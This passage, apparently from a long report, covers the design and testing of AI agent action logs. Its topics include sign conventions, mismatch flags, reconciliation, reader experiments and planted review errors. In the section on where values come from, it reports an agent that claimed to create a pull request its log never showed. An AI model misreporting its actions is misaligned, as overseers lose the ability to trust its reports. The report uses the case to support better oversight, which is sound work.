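A log can avoid ambiguity by showing direction in either the field's name or the number's sign, but not both. `shares_sold: -500` could mean a sale or, if the minus reverses "sold", a purchase. `position_change: -500` has one meaning once the log states the sign convention and whose position it is, which would also guard against a viewpoint error like Deutsche Bank's. The display should show the same sign as the data, and a minus sign is safer than brackets, which are also used for ordinary asides.

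Automatic checks can catch some wrong signs. XBRL US (2016) reported that errors covered by its first set of rules fell 64% between early 2015 and early 2016. (The match with the earlier 64% is a coincidence.) The rules also covered dates and mismatched values, and companies were gaining experience, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from sign checks. The group's president, Pryde (2024), still called negative-value errors "one of the most common" types, though a declining one.

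A rule can reject negative revenue because revenue should be positive. But such rules can't catch a wrong sign on an item that may properly be positive or negative, as XBRL International's *ESEF errors and common pitfalls* points out. For example, a change in a trading position could reasonably be +500 or −500. A log that also records the position before and after the change allows a different check, because the position before plus the change must equal the position after.

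### A second form of the direction

A controller who tells a pilot to "descend flight level 80" gives both a direction and a height, about 8,000 feet. If the aircraft is at 6,000 feet, the pilot knows at once that one of the two is wrong. Similarly, an entry such as "short 500 shares (−500)" gives the direction as both a word and a sign, so a reader can notice an error if they disagree.

If a reader misreads the word 5% of the time and the sign 5% of the time, independently, exactly one reading is wrong in 9.5% of cases. The two then disagree, and the reader can look again. Both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). With `disable_backups=false`, the reader needs both parts to get the direction, so a single misreading, which still happens in 9.5% of cases, produces a wrong answer with no warning.

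In practice the gain will be smaller, because many readers will read the word and skip the number, and someone who expects a purchase may misread both.

Colour is a poor second way to mark an entry's direction. On American trading screens, green usually marks a rise and red a fall, but the colours are reversed in mainland China, so two reviewers could read the same entry in opposite ways. Red-green colour blindness also affects about 8% of men of European ancestry. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, forbid using colour as the only visual way to convey information.

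Symbols also need care. Mintlify's *Execution plans* lists the ones Terraform uses: a plus for create, a tilde for update, a minus for destroy, and a plus and minus together for replace. These symbols show what happens to an object, but the effect of that change may be the opposite. If an agent creates a rule that blocks backups, the plan shows a plus even though the rule will stop the backups.

### Things the agent left alone

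"Did not delete the staging table" doesn't belong in the list of actions, because it doesn't describe an action. A separate list could record the table's state and what somebody checked: "Staging table: exists. Delete commands found: 0 in 212 logged calls. Second agent's calls: not checked."

The last part matters most, because without it a reader may take a search of one agent's calls as proof about everyone's calls. The list of things the agent left alone should include only those the user asked it not to touch, since an agent leaves almost everything untouched.

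Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of information. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. The participant felt that the other summaries had conveyed confidence with little reason for it.

### Flags for an unexpected direction

A reader who expects backups to be on may misread "off" as "on". A flag can prevent this by showing the requested and current states together: "Requested: backups on. Now: backups off."

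People can overlook a contradiction even when they have produced the evidence themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. In one, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a customer with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would still owe $50.

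In 35 of the 71 attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by running a test. In five of those 35, they looked at the result and didn't recognise the problem. Among those who handed in defective code, 79% rated their confidence at four or five out of five. People this confident are unlikely to click for more detail, so the flag should be visible without a click.

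The same experiment gives a reason to flag individual entries instead of putting a general warning at the top of the log. Some tasks had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. When the next task had a hidden defect, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, but it suggests that the extra care people take after a visible failure wears off quickly.

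Too many flags would also make people ignore them. As with the radiology checkers, false alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. If a checker wrongly flagged 2% of correct actions, it would raise about 118 false flags over a hundred sessions of 59 actions each.

Flagging every departure from the plan would be worse still. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and how far an agent strayed didn't predict whether developers later changed its code. The flag should appear only when the resulting state is the opposite of what the user or the plan specified.

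To flag a mismatch with the request, the software needs the expected state in a form it can compare. A language model could extract "backups: on" from the request, but it might misread a negative. It's safer for the user to confirm a short list of expected states before the agent starts. The software should mark entries with no expected state "no request to compare", because a reader might otherwise take a missing flag as approval, much as a tidier display made people more confident in wrong answers.

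### Where the values should come from

None of this helps if the agent writes the entry. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data reported "Created PR #117" (a pull request, which proposes changes to shared code), but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work and read files. An entry based on the agent's report could have followed the format perfectly and still recorded a creation that the log didn't show.

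The scaffold should fill in the action from the tool's result and the resulting state from an independent query, such as asking the broker for the account's position after the order. Each value needs a source and a timestamp. If there was no query, the entry should read "after: not checked" rather than give a state calculated from the call as if it had been observed.

Some record errors would still get through:

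| Record error | Would the tool's result reveal it? | Would an independent query? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims an action it never took | Yes, because there is no result | Usually |
| The tool accepts a request but never carries it out | No | Yes |
| The display code turns "false" into "backups off" | No | Yes, unless the answer passes through the same code |
| The query returns an outdated position | No | No |
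| Both sources use the other party's point of view | No | No |
| Somebody changes the setting after the query | No | No |

Checking a consequence catches more errors than rechecking the setting. If the backup service reports "next backup: 02:00", it's running and has a job scheduled. Rereading `disable_backups` would show only that the value is still false. The schedule doesn't prove that the backup will succeed, so someone has to check at 02:00 or later.

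### The sample lines rewritten

These versions assume that backups were off at first, and that the scaffold queried the broker, the backup service and the database.

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| `sell 500 shares` | Position: short 500 shares (−500), was 0. Agent sold 500. |
| `set disable_backups=false` | Backups: on, were off. Next backup: 02:00. |
| "Did not delete the staging table." | Staging table: exists. Delete commands found: 0 in 212 logged calls. |

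The first line needs the most explanation, so it makes the best full example. Suppose the user had asked for the account to end the day with no position in a company called XYZ. The structured entry could look like this:

```
{
  "action": "sell",
  "quantity": 500,
  "instrument": "XYZ shares",
  "point_of_view": "client account 17",
  "sign_convention": "owned is positive, owed is negative",
  "position_before": 0,
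  "position_change": -500,
  "position_after": -500,
  "account_gains_if_price": "falls",
  "order_status": "filled",
  "requested_position": 0,
  "flag": "position differs from request",
  "sources": {
    "position_before": "broker query, 14:02:05",
    "position_change": "order result, 14:02:07",
    "position_after": "broker query, 14:02:09"
  },
  "raw_call": "sell 500 shares"
}
```

And the person reviewing it would see:

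```
XYZ, account 17: SHORT 500 shares (-500), was 0. Agent sold 500.
Account gains if the price falls.
REQUESTED: 0 shares.
```

This flag covers slightly more than strict reversals, since the request was for no position and the result is a short position. The extra flags seem worthwhile for a trading account, because any unrequested position can lose money.

### Length, conflicts and negative facts

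Three-line entries make a log longer than one-line entries do, and people skim long logs. Better summaries can also take more time to use. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people spent an average of 525 seconds per task with the checklist, the most accurate summary, and about 390 seconds with each of the others, though the tasks differed.

But most actions don't need the full entry. Reading a file, for example, has no direction to misread. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That pattern would miss trades and many changes to settings. But even if ten times as many actions needed the full entry, a typical session of 59 actions would contain about two.

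A length limit makes sense for those entries. *CAP 413* allows at most three instructions or pieces of information in a radio message, and the example above has three lines. The resulting state comes first so that a reader who skims still sees it.

If an entry gives the direction twice, the two versions can disagree. The log should show any conflict, because silently keeping only one version could hide an error. For example, if the order result shows a sale of 500 shares from a position of zero, the position should be −500. If the broker reports +500, the entry should show both figures and the gap of 1,000. A gap of exactly twice the order size suggests a reversed sign, though the figures alone don't show which source has it.

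If an entry can record only the action or the observed state, the state is usually the better guide. For example, according to HashiCorp's documentation, the action listed for some values in one early version of Terraform might be inaccurate, but the "after" value was always right.

Some facts are naturally negative, and entries such as "The user refused permission" and "The project has no tests" already state them as plainly as possible. Changing the second to "Tests found: 0" would make it affirmative only in form. But when a "not" rules out one of several possibilities, the entry can give the actual value, such as "Log level: error" instead of "Log level not set to warning".

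Instructions are the hardest case, because rewording them can change their meaning. An agent told "Don't delete the staging table" could still empty it, which "Keep the staging table as it is" would rule out. The log entry should contain the user's exact words and, beside them, the state of the table, including its row count.

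## How to test whether readers get the direction right

The rewritten entry for `sell 500 shares` looks clearer than the original, but nobody has measured whether people read it correctly more often. There are three things to test, and each needs its own method:

- whether the software writes the right direction
- whether a reader can state the direction of a single entry
- whether a reviewer notices a reversed entry in a long log

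Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. An error in the record can mislead even a perfect reader, and someone who answers correctly when a question points to one entry may skim past the same entry when it is number 640 of 1,000. The software tests should come first, because they take little effort and an experiment with readers is wasted if the entries are wrong.

### Two spacecraft with reversed parts

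Spacecraft engineers have long tested for reversed directions, which they call polarity or phasing errors. A sensor mounted upside down or a missing minus sign can turn a spacecraft away from the Sun instead of towards it, and engineers can't rewire the spacecraft after launch.

In September 2004, a capsule from NASA's Genesis probe returned to Earth with particles collected from the Sun. Switches inside the capsule should have sensed it slowing down in the atmosphere and released the parachutes. But the switches were upside down because the design was wrong, according to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, so the parachutes never opened and the capsule hit the Utah desert.

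Engineers had planned to spin the unit in a centrifuge to check whether the switches responded to a force in the right direction, but they dropped that test and compared the drawings with those of an earlier spacecraft instead. The engineer who did this specialised in electronics, had little experience with mechanical drawings, and missed the error. Managers saw a line on a slide that ended "separate test not required" and assumed that another test would check the orientation. That test checked only that the circuit was continuous, which it would be even with the switches upside down. Similarly, a log test that checks only whether every trade produces an entry would pass even if the entries gave the wrong direction.

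NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million mission to map water on the Moon, in February 2025 and lost contact with it a day later. The probe's software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, NPR (2026) reported after NASA released an internal review.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces the pointing error to a fixed value in the software that had the wrong sign. Before launch, engineers tested the motors that turn the panels and found that a positive angle turned each motor clockwise, as the specification required. Somebody flagged that the two panels turned in opposite directions, but the team closed the flag with a note that the software would allow for this. However, the software defined each motor's axis as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, so its positive angles were anticlockwise.

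A test of the final software with the real panels should have exposed the mismatch. The project listed this test as essential, but the team never ran it in full. The review board blames the loss on both the wrong sign and several faults in the software that responded to emergencies, and thinks the team could have recovered from any one of these problems with enough time.

In *Lost in Translation*, their 2017 slides, Young and Novack list nine polarity errors in space systems. Engineers caught three before flight and fixed two in software after launch. One probe opened its parachute at the wrong altitude but still succeeded, and the other three errors destroyed or disabled the spacecraft. They give a rate of more than one error per 125 US launches since 1986. That figure seems to include an Apollo error from about 1968 and leaves out any reversals that nobody noticed.

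### Reversing the input

NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) calls for tests that run from the original input to the final output. It also recommends an independent observer, because people easily lose track of polarity when they move between frames of reference.

For an action log, the input is a real tool call in a test account and the output is the text on the reviewer's screen. A test of the trading entry could work like this:

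1. Start with no shares and buy 500. The screen should show "LONG 500 shares (+500)".
2. Return the account to zero and sell 500. The screen should show "SHORT 500 shares (-500)".
3. Compare the two entries. The word, the sign and the line about when the account gains should all have reversed. The company, the account and the number of shares should be the same.
4. Check one of the trades against the broker's own statement.

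The comparison in step 3 catches a display that always prints "LONG", or one that changes the sign but not the word. It can't catch code that shows every purchase as a sale and every sale as a purchase, because that output still reverses when the input does. The expected text in steps 1 and 2 should catch this, unless the tester shares the programmer's mistake. If both take the client's point of view where the log should take the bank's, the expected text will match the wrong output, and only step 4 will reveal the error.

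Some inputs should not reverse the final direction. An account that starts with 1,000 shares stays long whether it buys or sells 500, so only the change in position reverses. An order that returns an error should leave the position unchanged. The tests should cover both cases, as well as an order that takes the account from short to long.

One run of each case is usually enough, because simple display code gives the same output every time. The main exception is errors that depend on timing. Citadel Securities' code marked sales wrongly only while its position count was out of date, so testers should also send several orders in quick succession.

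Once the log is in use, the scaffold can keep checking it against the broker's record, a process accountants call reconciliation. It should compare individual trades and intraday positions, because errors like Deutsche Bank's and Citadel Securities' can fail to show up in an end-of-day total.

The second record has to be independent of the first. Young and Novack give an example in which people make an error once in 1,000 times and a test misses one error in 100, so an error gets through once in 100,000 times (0.001 × 0.01). But this assumes the test is no more likely to fail when somebody has made an error. If the engineer and the tester work from the same wrong diagram, the test may miss every error the diagram causes, leaving the rate at one in 1,000.

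### An experiment with minimal pairs

Correct entries can still mislead people, so the format has to be tested on readers. Experimenters could take 20 actions that have a direction and write each as a minimal pair, such as a purchase and a sale of 500 shares. They would write both entries in the old and new formats, and show each with a plan that it either matches or contradicts. This gives eight versions for each pair (2 × 2 × 2).

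Each participant should see only one version of an entry, because someone who has seen both versions will know which word to look for. Different participants should see different versions, so that every version gets the same mix of careful and careless readers.

The entries that contradict the plan are the most important, since expectation caused most of the wrong turns in the flight simulators. They should be uncommon, because if half the entries contradicted the plan, participants would soon stop relying on it, which real reviewers have little reason to do. Two out of 20 seems a reasonable compromise.

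The questions need care too. If an entry begins "SHORT 500 shares", anybody can answer "Is the account short?" by copying a word they may not understand. Questions about consequences avoid this:

| Entry | Question that readers can answer by copying | Question about a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 500 shares | Is the account short? | The price rises by $4. How much does the account gain or lose? |
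| Backup setting | Are backups on? | The disk fails at noon tomorrow. Will there be a copy from 02:00? |
| Staging table | Does the table exist? | A program looks for the table tonight. Will it find it? |

Asking how much the account gains or loses if the price rises works for both the old and new formats. "Who gains if the price falls?" works only for the old format, because the new one prints "Account gains if the price falls". Asking for an amount also separates reversals from other mistakes. If the right answer is a loss of $2,000, a participant who answers "a gain of $2,000" has made a polarity error, and one who answers "a loss of $200" has made an error of size.

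Both formats should give readers enough information to answer. For `sell 500 shares`, the old log needs an earlier entry showing the position before the sale. Otherwise readers may do better with the new format because it contains more facts, even if its wording is no clearer. The extra facts are an advantage, but they should be tested in a separate comparison where "can't tell" is sometimes the right answer.

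Besides accuracy, the experimenters should measure how long readers take, because the new entries are longer. They should also measure confidence, because readers who feel certain of a wrong answer are unlikely to check the raw call.

Wang and colleagues excluded people who made many errors from their experiment on negation. Doing the same here would be a mistake, because those are the people a new format should help. To remove participants who aren't trying, experimenters can include a few easy questions that have nothing to do with direction.

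### How many readings it takes

Suppose readers get the direction wrong in 7% of old entries and 2% of new ones. (These rates are invented.) A small experiment could easily miss the difference or find one by luck. Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, which is the significance level, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does, which is the power. The number of readings needed for each format is then roughly:

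*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.07 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.0196) / 0.0025, or about 266. A slightly more careful formula gives 269, so 270 is a sensible target. The experimenters would expect about 19 errors in the old format and five in the new one.

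Smaller differences need far more readings. Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 per format.

The formula also requires independent readings, and 20 answers from one person are not independent. Someone who misunderstands "short" will get every short position wrong. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of readings per person and *r* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from two different people) to 1 (identical). If each person reads 20 entries in one format and *r* is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the experiment needs about 530 readings per format, from 27 people.

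That is enough to measure the overall error rate, but not the error rate on entries that contradict the plan. If each person reads only two of those entries, the multiplier falls to 1.05, but 284 readings require 142 people per format. Having everyone read both formats would reduce the number of people needed, because each person's general carefulness would affect both sides of the comparison.

Readers who make no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent readings without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So by the usual 5% standard, 300 readings without an error rule out only true rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free readings gives a quick estimate of this limit. To lower it to 0.1%, the experimenters would need about 3,000 readings without an error.

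For a single entry, 1% may sound low enough. But a reviewer who reads 1,000 such entries would misread about ten.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The third test uses whole logs, because asking about a single entry draws attention to it, and reviewers have to decide for themselves which entries deserve attention. The experimenters reverse a few entries to contradict the user's request, then ask reviewers to flag any action that went in the wrong direction. Flagging a reversed entry is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm.

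Hits alone are a poor measure, because a reviewer who flagged every entry would score 100%. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates two reasons why hit rates differ. One is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell reversed entries from correct ones. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before raising a flag. In the standard formulas, *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes −2.05:

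sensitivity = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A reviewer who flags 70% of reversed entries and 2% of correct ones has a sensitivity of 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.57 and a criterion of 0.77. The positive criterion means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag. Another reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. The second reviewer catches more errors by flagging more entries, but is no better at telling reversed entries from correct ones. A new log format could raise the hit rate in the same way, so a test should report false alarms as well.

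As with the radiology checkers, most flags can be wrong when errors are rare. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is reversed, and the first reviewer reads 100,000 entries:

| | Entries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 100 | 70 |
| Correct | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,068 |

Only 70 of the 2,068 flags are right, or about 3%.

Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, since just under 5% of the flags would then be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise the share of correct flags to about 41%. A quick check of each flag, such as looking up the trade in the broker's statement, is therefore useful before anybody acts on it.

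### Why people miss rare errors

The example assumes that the reviewer catches 70% of reversals however rare they are. In practice, people searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They did this slowly enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

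| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% cancer | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work, but all six found seven of those 15 in the laboratory. The difference in healthy cases flagged could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. But only one radiologist read each cancer case during normal work, so the 30% depends partly on who happened to read which case.

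The formulas above give a criterion of 0.16 for normal work and −0.28 for the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in normal work, where it was rare. Their sensitivity was also lower in normal work, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. If that difference is real, they were also worse at recognising cancer when it was rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a wider review that combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, suggests that people usually change their criterion when targets are rare. Their criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher for rare targets than for common ones, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. (The paper reports the effect as −1.80 because the researchers subtracted the criterion for rare targets from the one for common targets.) Professionals were affected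 about as much as novices.

The true effect may be smaller, because small studies found larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The effect was also stronger when people were told after every answer whether they were right. Reviewers of agents' logs seldom get this feedback, so they may be less affected than people in such experiments.

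Applying these results to logs requires extrapolating in two ways. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of the displays, and few researchers have tested rates below 1%. The participants also looked for shapes, weapons or tumours, whereas a log reviewer reads words and compares them with a request. The change in criterion still seems likely to carry over, because it concerns how much evidence people want before they report something unusual. A reviewer who has read 900 correct entries has good reason to think that an odd-looking one is probably fine.

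Testing reviewers at a realistic rate of reversed entries requires them to read a lot of log. If one entry in 1,000 is reversed, they would have to read 50,000 entries to encounter 50 reversed ones. If they caught 35 of the 50, the true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, even if the 50 results were independent.

A test with more frequent errors is a partial substitute. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate averaged 0.40 when Ts were rare and 0.56 when they were common, but people who did well in one condition tended to do well in the other (correlation 0.67). A short test with many reversals could therefore help pick good reviewers, although it would make all of them look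 better than they are. It is unknown whether such a test would also rank log formats correctly.

The students who did best on rare targets were also the slowest to conclude that a display contained no T. A review test should therefore record how long people spend on logs without reversals, since someone who finishes those quickly may be giving up too soon.

### Planting errors on purpose

To measure its reviewers and keep them alert, an organisation could plant reversed entries in the logs they read and tell them at once when they spot one. Airports in many countries do this with luggage screeners, projecting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Experiments have had mixed results on whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones.

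Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated a screening service in which two people read every image. They compared this with having one person read each image and use the time saved to read extra images. The extra images all contained a target, and readers got feedback on them. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, participants looked for blurred discs that stood for tumours. Adding the extra images probably raised the hit rate, but it also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Participants' ability to tell images with a target from images without one stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

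The participants were mostly students, and only 14 people did the initial reading. The two systems also had different rules for confirming a finding, so the planted targets may not explain the whole rise in false alarms.

Ten years later, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from four experiments with letters. The researchers added probe trials, which always contained a target, to a search where real targets were uncommon. In the last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, and 80% of the targets in the probe trials were the same letter. The students' hit rate for real targets with that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

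The difficulty of the targets probably explains much of the disagreement. A T is easy to tell from an L once somebody looks straight at it, so people who report Ts more readily make almost no extra false reports. A blurred disc is easy to confuse with a noisy background, so people who report more discs will also report more false ones. Chen and Howe's other experiment, which used letters, gave weak evidence that planted targets improved sensitivity too. The teams also made different comparisons. Becker and colleagues compared people with and without planted targets, while Chen and Howe compared one reader with planted targets to two readers without them.

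Planted errors may work better with a clear log format than with a confusing one. If they make reviewers readier to flag entries, they would cause few false alarms with a format like "Requested: backups on. Now: backups off", where a contradiction is plain. With `disable_backups=true` and a long request, reviewers might well flag correct entries too.

Becker and colleagues also found that when all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. Eye movements recorded in another experiment suggest this is because people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had been seeing most. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps finding planted sales that should have been purchases may get better at checking trades but still miss a backup that was wrongly turned off. The planted entries should therefore include every kind of reversal that the organisation worries about.

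Telling reviewers about the planted errors they miss also seems worthwhile. In the last experiment, people improved on the rarely planted letter only if they got feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because feedback on every answer mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted targets instead reminds people that there are targets to look for.

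The number of planted entries depends on their purpose. Evans and colleagues added so few cancers that they could measure the radiologists' normal performance without changing it. Becker and colleagues wanted to improve performance, so they added 50 planted displays to every 150 or 250 real ones. At the lower rate, a log of 1,000 entries would need 200 planted reversals, which is a lot of extra reading. None of these experiments shows whether five or ten would be enough.

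Planted entries must never enter the action log, where an auditor could later mistake one for a record of what the agent did. The review software can add them to the copy on the reviewer's screen instead. It should also reveal each planted entry before the reviewer can act on it, as Evans and colleagues' system did when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case. Otherwise the reviewer might try to correct a setting that was already right.
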